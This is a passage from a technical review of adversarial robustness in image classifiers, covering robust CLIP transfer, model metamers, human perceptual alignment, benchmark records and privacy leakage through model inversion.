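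*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared TeCoA and FARE with ordinary CLIP and with ΔCLIP, the paper's own version, trained on attacked images from the start. The table gives each model's accuracy on clean images without further training. The TeCoA and FARE versions were trained with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255.

| Dataset | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
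| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 39.6% | 43.9% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 78.4% | 76.3% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 48.8% | 55.2% | 78.1% |
| Cars | 77.9% | 37.8% | 63.8% | 91.7% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 38.4% | 58.0% | 77.0% |
| Pets | 93.2% | 76.1% | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.2% | 37.8% |

Encoders made robust by fine-tuning mostly transfer worse than the original encoders. The loss is especially clear on CIFAR, where robust ImageNet networks had gained most. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra training overfits to ImageNet, which is far less varied than CLIP's original data. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also reports lower clean accuracy for robust CLIP models on 13 datasets. But these tests depend on how well image embeddings match caption embeddings, so a new linear classifier trained on the image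 embeddings might recover some of the loss.

Adversarial training from the start avoids most of this loss. ΔCLIP roughly matches ordinary CLIP on clean images and keeps 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet under an $L_\infty$ attack of 4/255, which reduces ordinary CLIP to zero. But ΔCLIP is also larger, takes larger images, and was trained on different data. Its lead on Cars is probably due largely to the data, since an ordinary CLIP model trained on another public collection scores 89.6%. Without an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, the comparison can't show whether adversarial pretraining itself helps or harms transfer.

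The results are similar when the encoder supplies images to a language model. Wang and colleagues built a version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, on each encoder. On a standard set of questions, the version with ordinary CLIP scored 76.6%, ΔCLIP 75.9%, FARE 67.8% and TeCoA 62.9%. Ordinary CLIP here took images of the same size as ΔCLIP, and ΔCLIP no longer had the small lead it had held over a lower-resolution version.

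Later fine-tuning methods have improved accuracy on attacked images. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports average accuracy on questions about these images 1.4 points higher than FARE and 0.6 points higher than TeCoA, at an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. These gains do not show better transfer on clean images.

The computation required also limits adoption. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times as much computation, and training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of specialised chips. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that PaliGemma, another model that answers questions about images, keeps its encoder frozen, so making the encoder robust would mean retraining the whole model. The protection is also narrow. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found that CLIP encoders trained against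 $L_\infty$ attacks were still vulnerable to $L_2$ attacks and to conspicuous patches.

The main exception to the loss on clean images is judging how similar two images are. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found that robust versions of CLIP and of DINO, an encoder trained without captions, agree with human similarity judgements more often than the originals do. They also tested a filter that labels a picture as safe or unsafe by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. On clean images, the filter caught 92.2% of unsafe pictures with the FARE version of CLIP and 91.6% with ordinary CLIP. When an attacker altered the unsafe pictures so that the filter would label them safe, it still caught 75.0% with the FARE version but only 4.2% with ordinary CLIP.

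## How closely robust models match human perception

Robust CLIP encoders match human judgments of which pictures look alike better than non-robust ones do, but this is a narrow comparison, and much of the earlier evidence consists of pictures that looked right to the researchers who made them. Calling a robust network "human-like" can mean that people recognise the images it produces, that it makes the mistakes people make, or that its internal processing resembles the brain's. These claims need separate tests because a network can pass one and fail another.

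### Images that a network treats as the same

Metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of coloured light, that people cannot tell apart because they cause the same response at some stage of sensory processing. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image does.

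To make one, they used representation inversion, but matched the activations at any chosen stage of the network, not just the last one before the classifier. Let $A$ be the photograph's activations at that stage and $A'$ those of the synthetic image. Starting from random noise, they took 24,000 steps to reduce

$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

Each stage of the network receives only the output of the stage before it, so a match at one stage produces a match at all later ones. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than the activations of randomly paired images matched each other, and if the network put the metamer and the photograph in the same category.

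An adversarial example shows that a network is sensitive to a difference people ignore. A metamer tests for the opposite fault, because if people cannot recognise it, the network is insensitive to a difference that matters to them. Adversarial training penalises only unwanted sensitivity, so it is not guaranteed to make metamers recognisable.

Feather and colleagues analysed answers from 270 people in 12 online experiments with images. Each person saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, then chose one of 16 categories. People got roughly 89% of ordinary photographs right, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

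For all ten standard networks, people recognized metamers from later stages less well. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the photographs, but many from the last stages looked like noise, and people's accuracy in naming them was close to chance. Networks trained without labels had the same problem. So did networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which rules out a preference for texture as the main cause.

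Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in every version tested, but those from late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. Kaur and colleagues had obtained readable gradients by training with noise, but their noise was much stronger. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an $L_2$ length of about 194 on a 224-by-224 colour image, whereas adversarial training on such images usually limits changes to a length of a few units.

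Feather and colleagues also added a penalty favouring smooth images when they generated metamers from a standard AlexNet. This made the metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. In similar experiments with speech, 120 listeners tried to identify a word from 793 options. Adversarial training usually made these metamers easier to recognise too, so the effect is not limited to images.

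### More robust networks are not always more recognisable

Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the robustness of 26 visual networks and the recognisability of their final-stage metamers. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. A sample of 25 could miss a moderate relationship, but a strong one is unlikely, which suggests that robustness itself may not be what makes metamers recognisable.

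A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet gives more direct evidence. The first filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, which prevents coarse sampling from creating false patterns. The second begins with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the primate brain. The two were about equally robust, but the first had much more recognisable metamers, especially at intermediate stages.

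Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 but did better on those from adversarially trained networks. Their average success rate closely tracked that of human participants. This suggests that each standard network is insensitive to its own arbitrary set of differences, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. A robust network may therefore look more human partly because it is less unusual among recognition systems.

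### Changing what people report seeing

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether image changes computed on a robust network would alter people's answers. They used PGD to move animal photographs either away from the correct category or towards a chosen one. They computed the changes on a standard ResNet-50 and three robust versions with $L_2$ training limits of 1, 3 and 10. In the experiment, 119 people saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine categories.

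The main results use changes with an $L_2$ length of 30, about a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Spread evenly, such a change moves each colour value by about 8% of its range. Random changes of this size left people's answers largely unaffected, as did changes computed on the standard network. When the changes were computed on the network trained at a limit of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When these changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph from the target category had no such effect at this size.

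Longer viewing made little difference, at least up to 0.8 seconds. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, with a success rate of 55%. A moderate amount of robust training worked best, as it did for the similarity between gradients and the diffusion score. A training limit of 1 gave weaker effects on people, and a limit of 10 was less efficient than 3.

Gaziv and colleagues use the term "wormholes" for these small image changes that shift human perception from one category to another. Someone who changes their answer to "turtle" isn't necessarily mistaken, because the altered photograph may now contain a recognisable turtle. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people recognise the features a robust network adds, but weaker evidence that they share its errors.

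A change of 30 is ten times the limit used to train the most effective network. Changes made with that network had to reach a size of about 9 before people chose the target category even 10% of the time. Changes also had to be roughly twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a separately trained robust network.

### Using a robust network to teach people

If a robust network picks out features that people use, emphasising those features should make a picture easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, tested this by showing people pictures of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. They changed the pixels to raise a robust ResNet-50's logit for the correct class. People's accuracy rose from 75% on the original images to 84% on images changed within an $L_2$ limit of 20. Three ordinary methods for improving contrast or lighting had no significant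 effect.

The same logit, measured on a picture before enhancement, also predicted how hard people would find the picture. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the logit was higher for the correct one about 72% of the time. It predicted difficulty better than earlier measures did, but it leaves much of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

Talbot and colleagues then used the network to teach people unfamiliar categories. Learners began with easier, enhanced pictures. Over the first six of eight training blocks, the pictures became harder and the enhancement faded. Learners were then tested on new, unaltered pictures. The table gives the results for four kinds of moth and four kinds of skin lesion. In both cases, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

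| Training pictures | Moth accuracy | Moth training time | Lesion accuracy | Lesion training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 14.0 min | 38% | 13.5 min |
| Enhanced, fading over time | 58% | 11.8 min | 45% | 13.1 min |
| Enhanced, shuffled | 53% | 15.1 min | 39% | 13.3 min |
| Selected, easy to hard | 49% | 13.9 min | 44% | 11.5 min |
| Selected, shuffled | 58% | 12.6 min | 45% | 11.0 min |
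| Enhanced and selected | 60% | 11.1 min | 47% | 10.5 min |

The paper's headline gains of 33% to 72% are relative increases in the margin of accuracy above guessing. For skin lesions, that margin rose from about 13 to 22 percentage points. The smallest gain was on a third task, distinguishing two kinds of colon tissue.

Enhancement alone helped, so people can learn something from the network's changes that carries over to ordinary pictures. However, showing easier pictures in random order worked about as well, and the combined method was not significantly more accurate than either approach. Strong enhancement can also hide real variety. In a pilot experiment, enhanced images of benign moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. The skin dataset contains mostly images of pale skin, so enhancement might teach doctors a biased idea of what melanoma looks like.

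### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

Attacks within the usual limits allow a more direct comparison of human and model errors. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports that the record-setting CIFAR-10 network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Three members of the research team labelled those attacked images, and their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions.

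The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of these, or about 280 images, most human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. That is roughly 11% of all the images that fooled the network, so most of its errors were not typical human errors.

If people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be about 90%. This figure does not measure human robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network and nobody can run the same attack on a person's visual system. Excluding the 727 doubtful images from the benchmark raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

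*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles (2025)* describes similar cases on CIFAR-100. Attacks within the 8/255 limit turned a house into a road and a sea into a mountain, according to both the model and human observers. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

People have a clearer advantage over models when the changes to an image are conspicuous. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness (2025)*, six people identified more than 93% of pictures covered by geometric masks at every difficulty level. An adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50 performed much better than most of the other models tested, whose performance often fell sharply even at the easy level.

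A harder test uses images on which robust networks disagree. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four highly robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for images that two of them confidently put in different classes. They searched the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator, so that the results would look like objects rather than noise. The search produced 1,008 images, and 60 people chose between the two classes, with ten answers per image.

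Each of the four networks matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority opinion of other participants predicted an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because when two networks give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with each person. The result is still informative because no network did clearly better than the others, even though people mostly agreed with one another.

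A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not involved in creating the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so these networks capture something about human categories. But the images are deliberately difficult, and the gap may be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

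### Exponential misalignment

Reznik and colleagues found particular images that separate people from networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how large the whole region of disagreement is. For a class $c$, they define a network's perceptual manifold as every possible image to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%:

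$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample from this set, the researchers started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise the probability of the class until it passed 90%.

They measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions, the perpendicular directions in which they vary independently:

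$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is about 1.4, because one direction has most of the variance.

The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second distance is more than $m$ times the first with probability $m^{-d}$. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a line, but for only about one in a thousand points in ten dimensions. This measure underestimates high dimensions unless the sample is very large, so its values for networks are lower bounds.

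| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction had two settings, 10 directions would give about a thousand images and 250 would give about $10^{75}$.

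They argue that this explains adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction fills much of image space, so almost any image lies close to it. In a simplified model, the set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in image space. Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance from a random image. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

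Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimension and were farther from random noise. The same trends appeared on ImageNet, where the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was above 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for real photographs of one class. Samples from a CIFAR-10 network with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise for every class, while a network with 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation were barely closer to those of real photographs than chance would predict.

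The evidence that high dimension causes the vulnerability is weaker than these correlations suggest, because some of the link between dimension and robustness comes from the sampling method. A small change to a noise image is enough to make a standard network confident, so its samples stay close to the noise they started from. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. With a more robust network, the search has to change the noise more, so the samples have more in common.

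The comparison with people is also loose. Salvatore and colleagues use real photographs to stand in for everything people would confidently call a cat, but people also recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours and through static. Strictly speaking, the network's set of cat images and the human set both extend in every direction, because a tiny change to any pixel leaves the cat recognisable. Robust networks also give only 60% to 70% confidence to the CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold leaves out many ordinary photographs.

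These objections are more about how large the gap is than whether it exists. Highly robust networks still confidently classify images that look meaningless to people, which is consistent with the metamer results.

### Recordings from a monkey's visual cortex

A network can give similar answers to a person's while processing images differently, so some researchers have compared networks with brain activity directly. For *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues recorded activity in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects.

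An attack needs a gradient, and nobody can compute one for a brain, so Guo and colleagues fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses at 21 recording sites and attacked this model with PGD. They showed the monkey the original and altered images, retrained the model on the new responses, and repeated the cycle over six days. For each site, they divided the change in response under attack by the site's usual variation across natural images.

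The sites were about ten times less sensitive than comparable units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two networks trained with an $L_2$ limit of 3. The sites' true sensitivity may be higher, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them.

A change with an $L_2$ length of about 4 was enough, on average, for an image from a site's least preferred category to produce as strong a response as images from its most preferred category. At a length of 10, the response rose to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category. Yet the altered images usually did not look like that category, so a change can strongly affect part of the visual system without producing a picture that people recognise.

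Guo and colleagues compared how much brain cells and network units react, but this does not establish that the two react to the same things. An adversarially trained network was the best starting point for their model of the sites, which gives some support for a deeper similarity. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues in which robust networks were better than standard ones at finding images that control neural responses.

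Feather and colleagues compared their visual networks using Brain-Score, which mainly measures how well a network's activations predict neural recordings. The scores varied little between networks and had no significant correlation with how recognisable the networks' metamers were. A network can therefore predict brain responses fairly well and still discard information that people need to recognise an object.

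Many of the visible features that robust networks use can fairly be called human-like, since people can name them and even learn from them. The term does not yet fairly describe where these networks draw the boundaries between categories, or everything they ignore. Even fully recognisable metamers would not prove that a network perceives as people do because, as Feather and colleagues point out, a model that merely copied its input would pass their test without being able to recognise anything. Gaziv and colleagues also do not claim that people acquire their robustness through anything like adversarial training.

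## What norm-bounded training has done for security

Researchers developed adversarial training to stop attackers from fooling classifiers, and a network can learn many human-like features and still be fooled. Since 2017, adversarial training has become much better at defending against perturbations within the norm bound. Its value to a real system depends on whether attackers have any reason to keep their perturbations within that bound.

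### What real attackers need

Gilmer and colleagues examined the security case for studying small changes by asking what the attackers of actual systems can submit. They distinguished five situations:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change to a given image that people cannot detect | None found |
| Any version of a given image or video that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
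| Anything that looks innocent to people nearby | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The usual norm-ball rule comes closest to the first row, and more than fifty papers on defences had used it. Yet Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an undetectable change. For example, someone pirating a boxing match can alter the video visibly, because viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. A subtle change might escape notice for longer or be easier to deny, but the attacker doesn't need one.

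They also examined the examples that defence papers gave as motivation. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who wants to avoid tickets gains little from a number plate that only software misreads, because a person may review the photograph. A spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs works against both the software and the reviewer.

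Attackers may still use small changes to an image when they work. In tests by Croce and colleagues, such changes got most unsafe pictures past a filter built on ordinary CLIP. Blocking small changes helps if the attacker's other options are harder or more expensive, which varies by system.

### Errors that need no attack

In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the test-set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images, so it makes this attack easier. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4% of unmodified test images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best standard model. An attacker who picked test images at random would need about 16 tries on average against the robust model and about 200 against the standard one.

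This attack suits someone who has many images to choose from and benefits from any error, such as a troll who wants to get any offensive picture past a filter. It is useless to someone who must post one particular photograph, although cropping or rotating it provides more attempts. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the critique, cites a test in which picking the worst of ten random shifts and rotations for each image reduced accuracy by 26% on MNIST, 72% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet.

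In a separate subsection of the paper, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about test error. He argued that a benchmark's test images may differ from what a deployed model receives, especially when an attacker is present. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. For example, the points that the fast gradient sign method reaches have zero volume in image space, but an undefended model almost always misclassifies them.

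Gilmer and colleagues mention another result that supports this view. On an artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that misclassified fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs.

Goodfellow proposed choosing a model according to how often an attacker will be present. Suppose attackers supply a share $q$ of the inputs and always fool the standard model. Let $c_s$ and $c_r$ be the clean accuracies of the standard and robust models, and $r$ the robust model's accuracy under attack. The robust model makes fewer errors overall if

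$$(1-q)\,c_r + q\,r > (1-q)\,c_s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{c_s - c_r}{(c_s - c_r) + r}$$

In a comparison Goodfellow uses as an example, one defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that attackers stay within the norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues object mainly to the second assumption.

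### A leading defence outside its ball

The network of Mądry and colleagues was the leading defence on MNIST in 2018, and nobody had broken it within its $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues tested it under a different rule, which required only that the image still clearly show the original digit.

One attack could change only the background, defined as pixels more than two steps from the nearest bright pixel, counting steps horizontally and vertically. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no information about the network's weights, architecture or training data, added a line at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

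Gilmer and colleagues were not surprised, because the network had trained only against small changes. The background changes were so large in every $L_p$ norm that any norm ball containing them would also contain images of other digits. Better training within norm balls is therefore unlikely to stop this attack. They concluded that, without knowledge of an attacker's limits, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security".

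### The best results so far

Bunzel collected results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model in each category in July 2026. The last column applies Goodfellow's reasoning to these figures to give the share of inputs that attackers would have to supply before the robust model made fewer errors than the best standard one.

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best standard model, clean | Break-even share of attacks |
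|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 31.9% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 16.4% |

Robustness within the norm ball has improved. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy against twenty PGD steps. The record is now 75.3% against AutoAttack, a stronger test, and people also misread some of the attacked images that the record-holding model gets wrong. But under attack, the best ImageNet model still gets more than a third of images wrong, which is far too many for a system that relies on the classifier alone.

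All four records belong to versions of MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adjusts a network after adversarial training. As of July 2026, the leaderboard had no newer models. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

The $L_\infty$ figures are probably close to the lowest that known attacks can achieve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoAttack with a larger pool of attacks on 30 robust models. On a scale where 100% means matching the combined results of the whole pool, AutoAttack scored at least 98.3% on every model for $L_\infty$ changes, but as low as 93.7% for $L_2$ changes.

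### Other norms and larger changes

A robust accuracy figure describes one point on a curve. For each of $n$ test images $x_i$, let $d(x_i)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model err, or zero if the model is already wrong. The accuracy at limit $\epsilon$ is the share of images that need a larger change:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i) > \epsilon\big]$$

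Two models' curves can cross, so the model that is better at the benchmark's limit may be worse at another. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $L_2$ limit, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. When they varied the $L_\infty$ limit, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. They found only one pair that swapped places above the benchmark's $L_\infty$ limit, so most of the $L_\infty$ reordering apparently happens at smaller limits.

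A model can lose much of its robustness when an attack uses a different norm from the one it was trained against. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten robust CIFAR-10 models, which is apparently how much accuracy they lose when the attacker can choose the most damaging norm. The current leading models are stronger than these ten and may behave differently. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that a network trained against $L_2$ attacks was only marginally better than an undefended one against some large distortions.

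Training against several norms at once improves robustness to attacks not used in training. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) tested CIFAR-10 networks on such attacks. When the attacker could choose the most effective of them, the best multi-norm networks were almost twice as accurate as the best of the others.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on six attacks beyond the usual norms. Five of the attacks do not limit pixel changes by an $L_p$ norm. They warp the image, alter its compressed JPEG form, or add fog, snow or striped noise. The attacker can, for example, adjust the brightness and direction of the snowflakes until the network makes a mistake. The sixth attack limits the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute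 changes to all pixel values.

For each attack $A$, Kang and colleagues tested six strengths $\epsilon_k$ and compared the network's accuracy with the best accuracy they could get by training against that attack:

$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy after training on } A \text{ at } \epsilon_k}$$

The "unforeseen" score in the table is the average over all six attacks. The $L_2$ limit is on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

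| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on $L_\infty$ attacks | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$ limit 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| $L_\infty$ limit 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$ limit 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$ limit 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$ limit of about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

These results support both sides. Norm-bounded training more than tripled the unforeseen score, so its protection extends well outside the norm ball. But the $L_\infty$ score kept rising after the unforeseen score had begun to fall, so choosing a defence by its $L_\infty$ score alone would have meant choosing a worse one. The best $L_2$ network was hardly better than a standard one against fog. Training against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks together took twice as much computation and raised the best unforeseen score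 only to 50.9.

Kang and colleagues also found some protection without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of altered images, raised the unforeseen score of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly increased its clean accuracy.

All these attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. An attacker who accepts any error has an easier task, so accuracy against such an attacker could be lower than in these tests.

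### Protection in deployed systems

There is little direct evidence of what companies use. *Ares* (2022), which describes a simulator for contests between attackers and defenders, cites an earlier survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but considered the threat "futuristic". They also lacked tools to study or reduce it. The survey is several years old, and awareness has probably grown since.

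Products often rely on protections around the classifier that can stop an attacker who has already fooled it. Gilmer and colleagues cite Apple's Face ID, which checks a depth map and a thermal image of the face as well as an ordinary picture. A social media site can ban an account after one forbidden upload and let users report pictures that its filter missed. A voice assistant can announce each command it receives, so its owner notices a hidden one.

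Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar approach to language models, in which researchers and companies increasingly combine several layers of defence and keep details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users from harmful content, but warn that it also prevents outsiders from testing the defences rigorously. By contrast, anyone can reproduce the results of a norm-ball benchmark, but few attackers have to stay within the norm ball.

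### Readable features as a privacy risk

The readable gradients and invertible representations of robust networks may also help an attacker. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a trained network tries to recreate what its training data looked like. If the network identifies a company's employees by their faces, the attack may produce a recognisable likeness of one of them.

Mejia and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to model inversion. Song, Shokri and Mittal found that year that it could also help attackers tell whether a particular example had been in the training data.

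In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested a much wider range of face-recognition networks. They compared an undefended network with networks using nine privacy defences, adversarial training at two strengths, and MixUp, a common method that trains on blended images. They used two architectures and two collections of face photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA. The attacker knows the network's weights and uses an image generator that keeps the reconstructions looking like faces.

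Smith and colleagues measured leakage using two separate classifiers, called judges, to predict who is in each reconstruction. One judge had standard training and the other had adversarial training. The table gives the share of reconstructions that each judge identified correctly when the attacked network was a ResNet-152.

| Attacked network | FaceScrub, standard judge | FaceScrub, robust judge | CelebA, standard judge | CelebA, robust judge |
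|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Weaker adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

Adversarial training reduces measured leakage when a standard network is used to judge the pictures, but greatly increases it when a robust network is used to judge the same pictures. Smith and colleagues argue that the standard judge fails to detect visible facial features that robust networks reveal. That is plausible, but a robust judge may also give higher scores to images made with another robust network. Inception had a similar problem when it gave surprisingly high scores to the pictures that Santurkar and colleagues generated with a classifier.

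Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as correct. They also measured the distance between the reconstructions and the real photographs in the representation of FaceNet, a face-recognition network. By this measure, the network with weaker adversarial training usually leaked slightly more than the undefended one, and the network with stronger adversarial training leaked less. The claim that adversarial training increases leakage therefore depends heavily on the robust judge. A test with human judges would help settle the question.

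The evidence for a broader link between robustness and leakage is stronger. Smith and colleagues took a formula that predicts leakage from a network's clean and robust accuracy, fitted it to the undefended network and three of the defences, and tested it on the other defences, MixUp and the adversarially trained networks. The fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.60 with the usual attack and judge, and 0.74 when they adapted the attack to each network and used the robust judge. The adapted attacks also recovered more from nearly every network, so earlier tests had overstated how well the privacy defences worked.

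The main exception to the rise in leakage was a network that its designers had deliberately made less robust. On FaceScrub, the standard judge identified only 5.8% of the reconstructions from this network, even after the attack was adapted, and the network's clean accuracy was still 94.1%. But it is a research tool and would be easy to fool with adversarial examples. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence can protect privacy without losing robustness.

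They suggest that robustness matters because the image generator limits the attack to changes that keep a face looking like a face. Srinivas and colleagues had found that the gradients of robust networks point more in such directions, which would let the attack follow them further. But a direct measure of the match between the gradients and the generator predicted leakage poorly, with a fit of only 0.09 on the held-out networks. Readable gradients are also an unreliable sign of leakage, since one privacy defence had gradients that clearly traced the eyes, nose and mouth, yet the usual attack recovered little from it.

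The risk is also limited in practice because the attack needs the network's weights and a large collection of similar images, and it produces a likeness of a person rather than a copy of a particular photograph. The risk matters most when a class corresponds to a private individual.

### The defenders' case

Robustness within a norm ball is necessary but not sufficient for security, as Rando and colleagues also point out. An attacker who can make both small and large changes can always choose a small one, so a model's accuracy against that attacker cannot exceed its accuracy against small changes alone. Low accuracy within the ball is therefore clear evidence of weakness, but a model with high accuracy there may still fail against larger changes.

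Norm balls also make mathematical guarantees possible, such as the $L_2$ radius that comes with randomized smoothing. If the base network gives one answer with probability at least $p$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p$ is above one half, that radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

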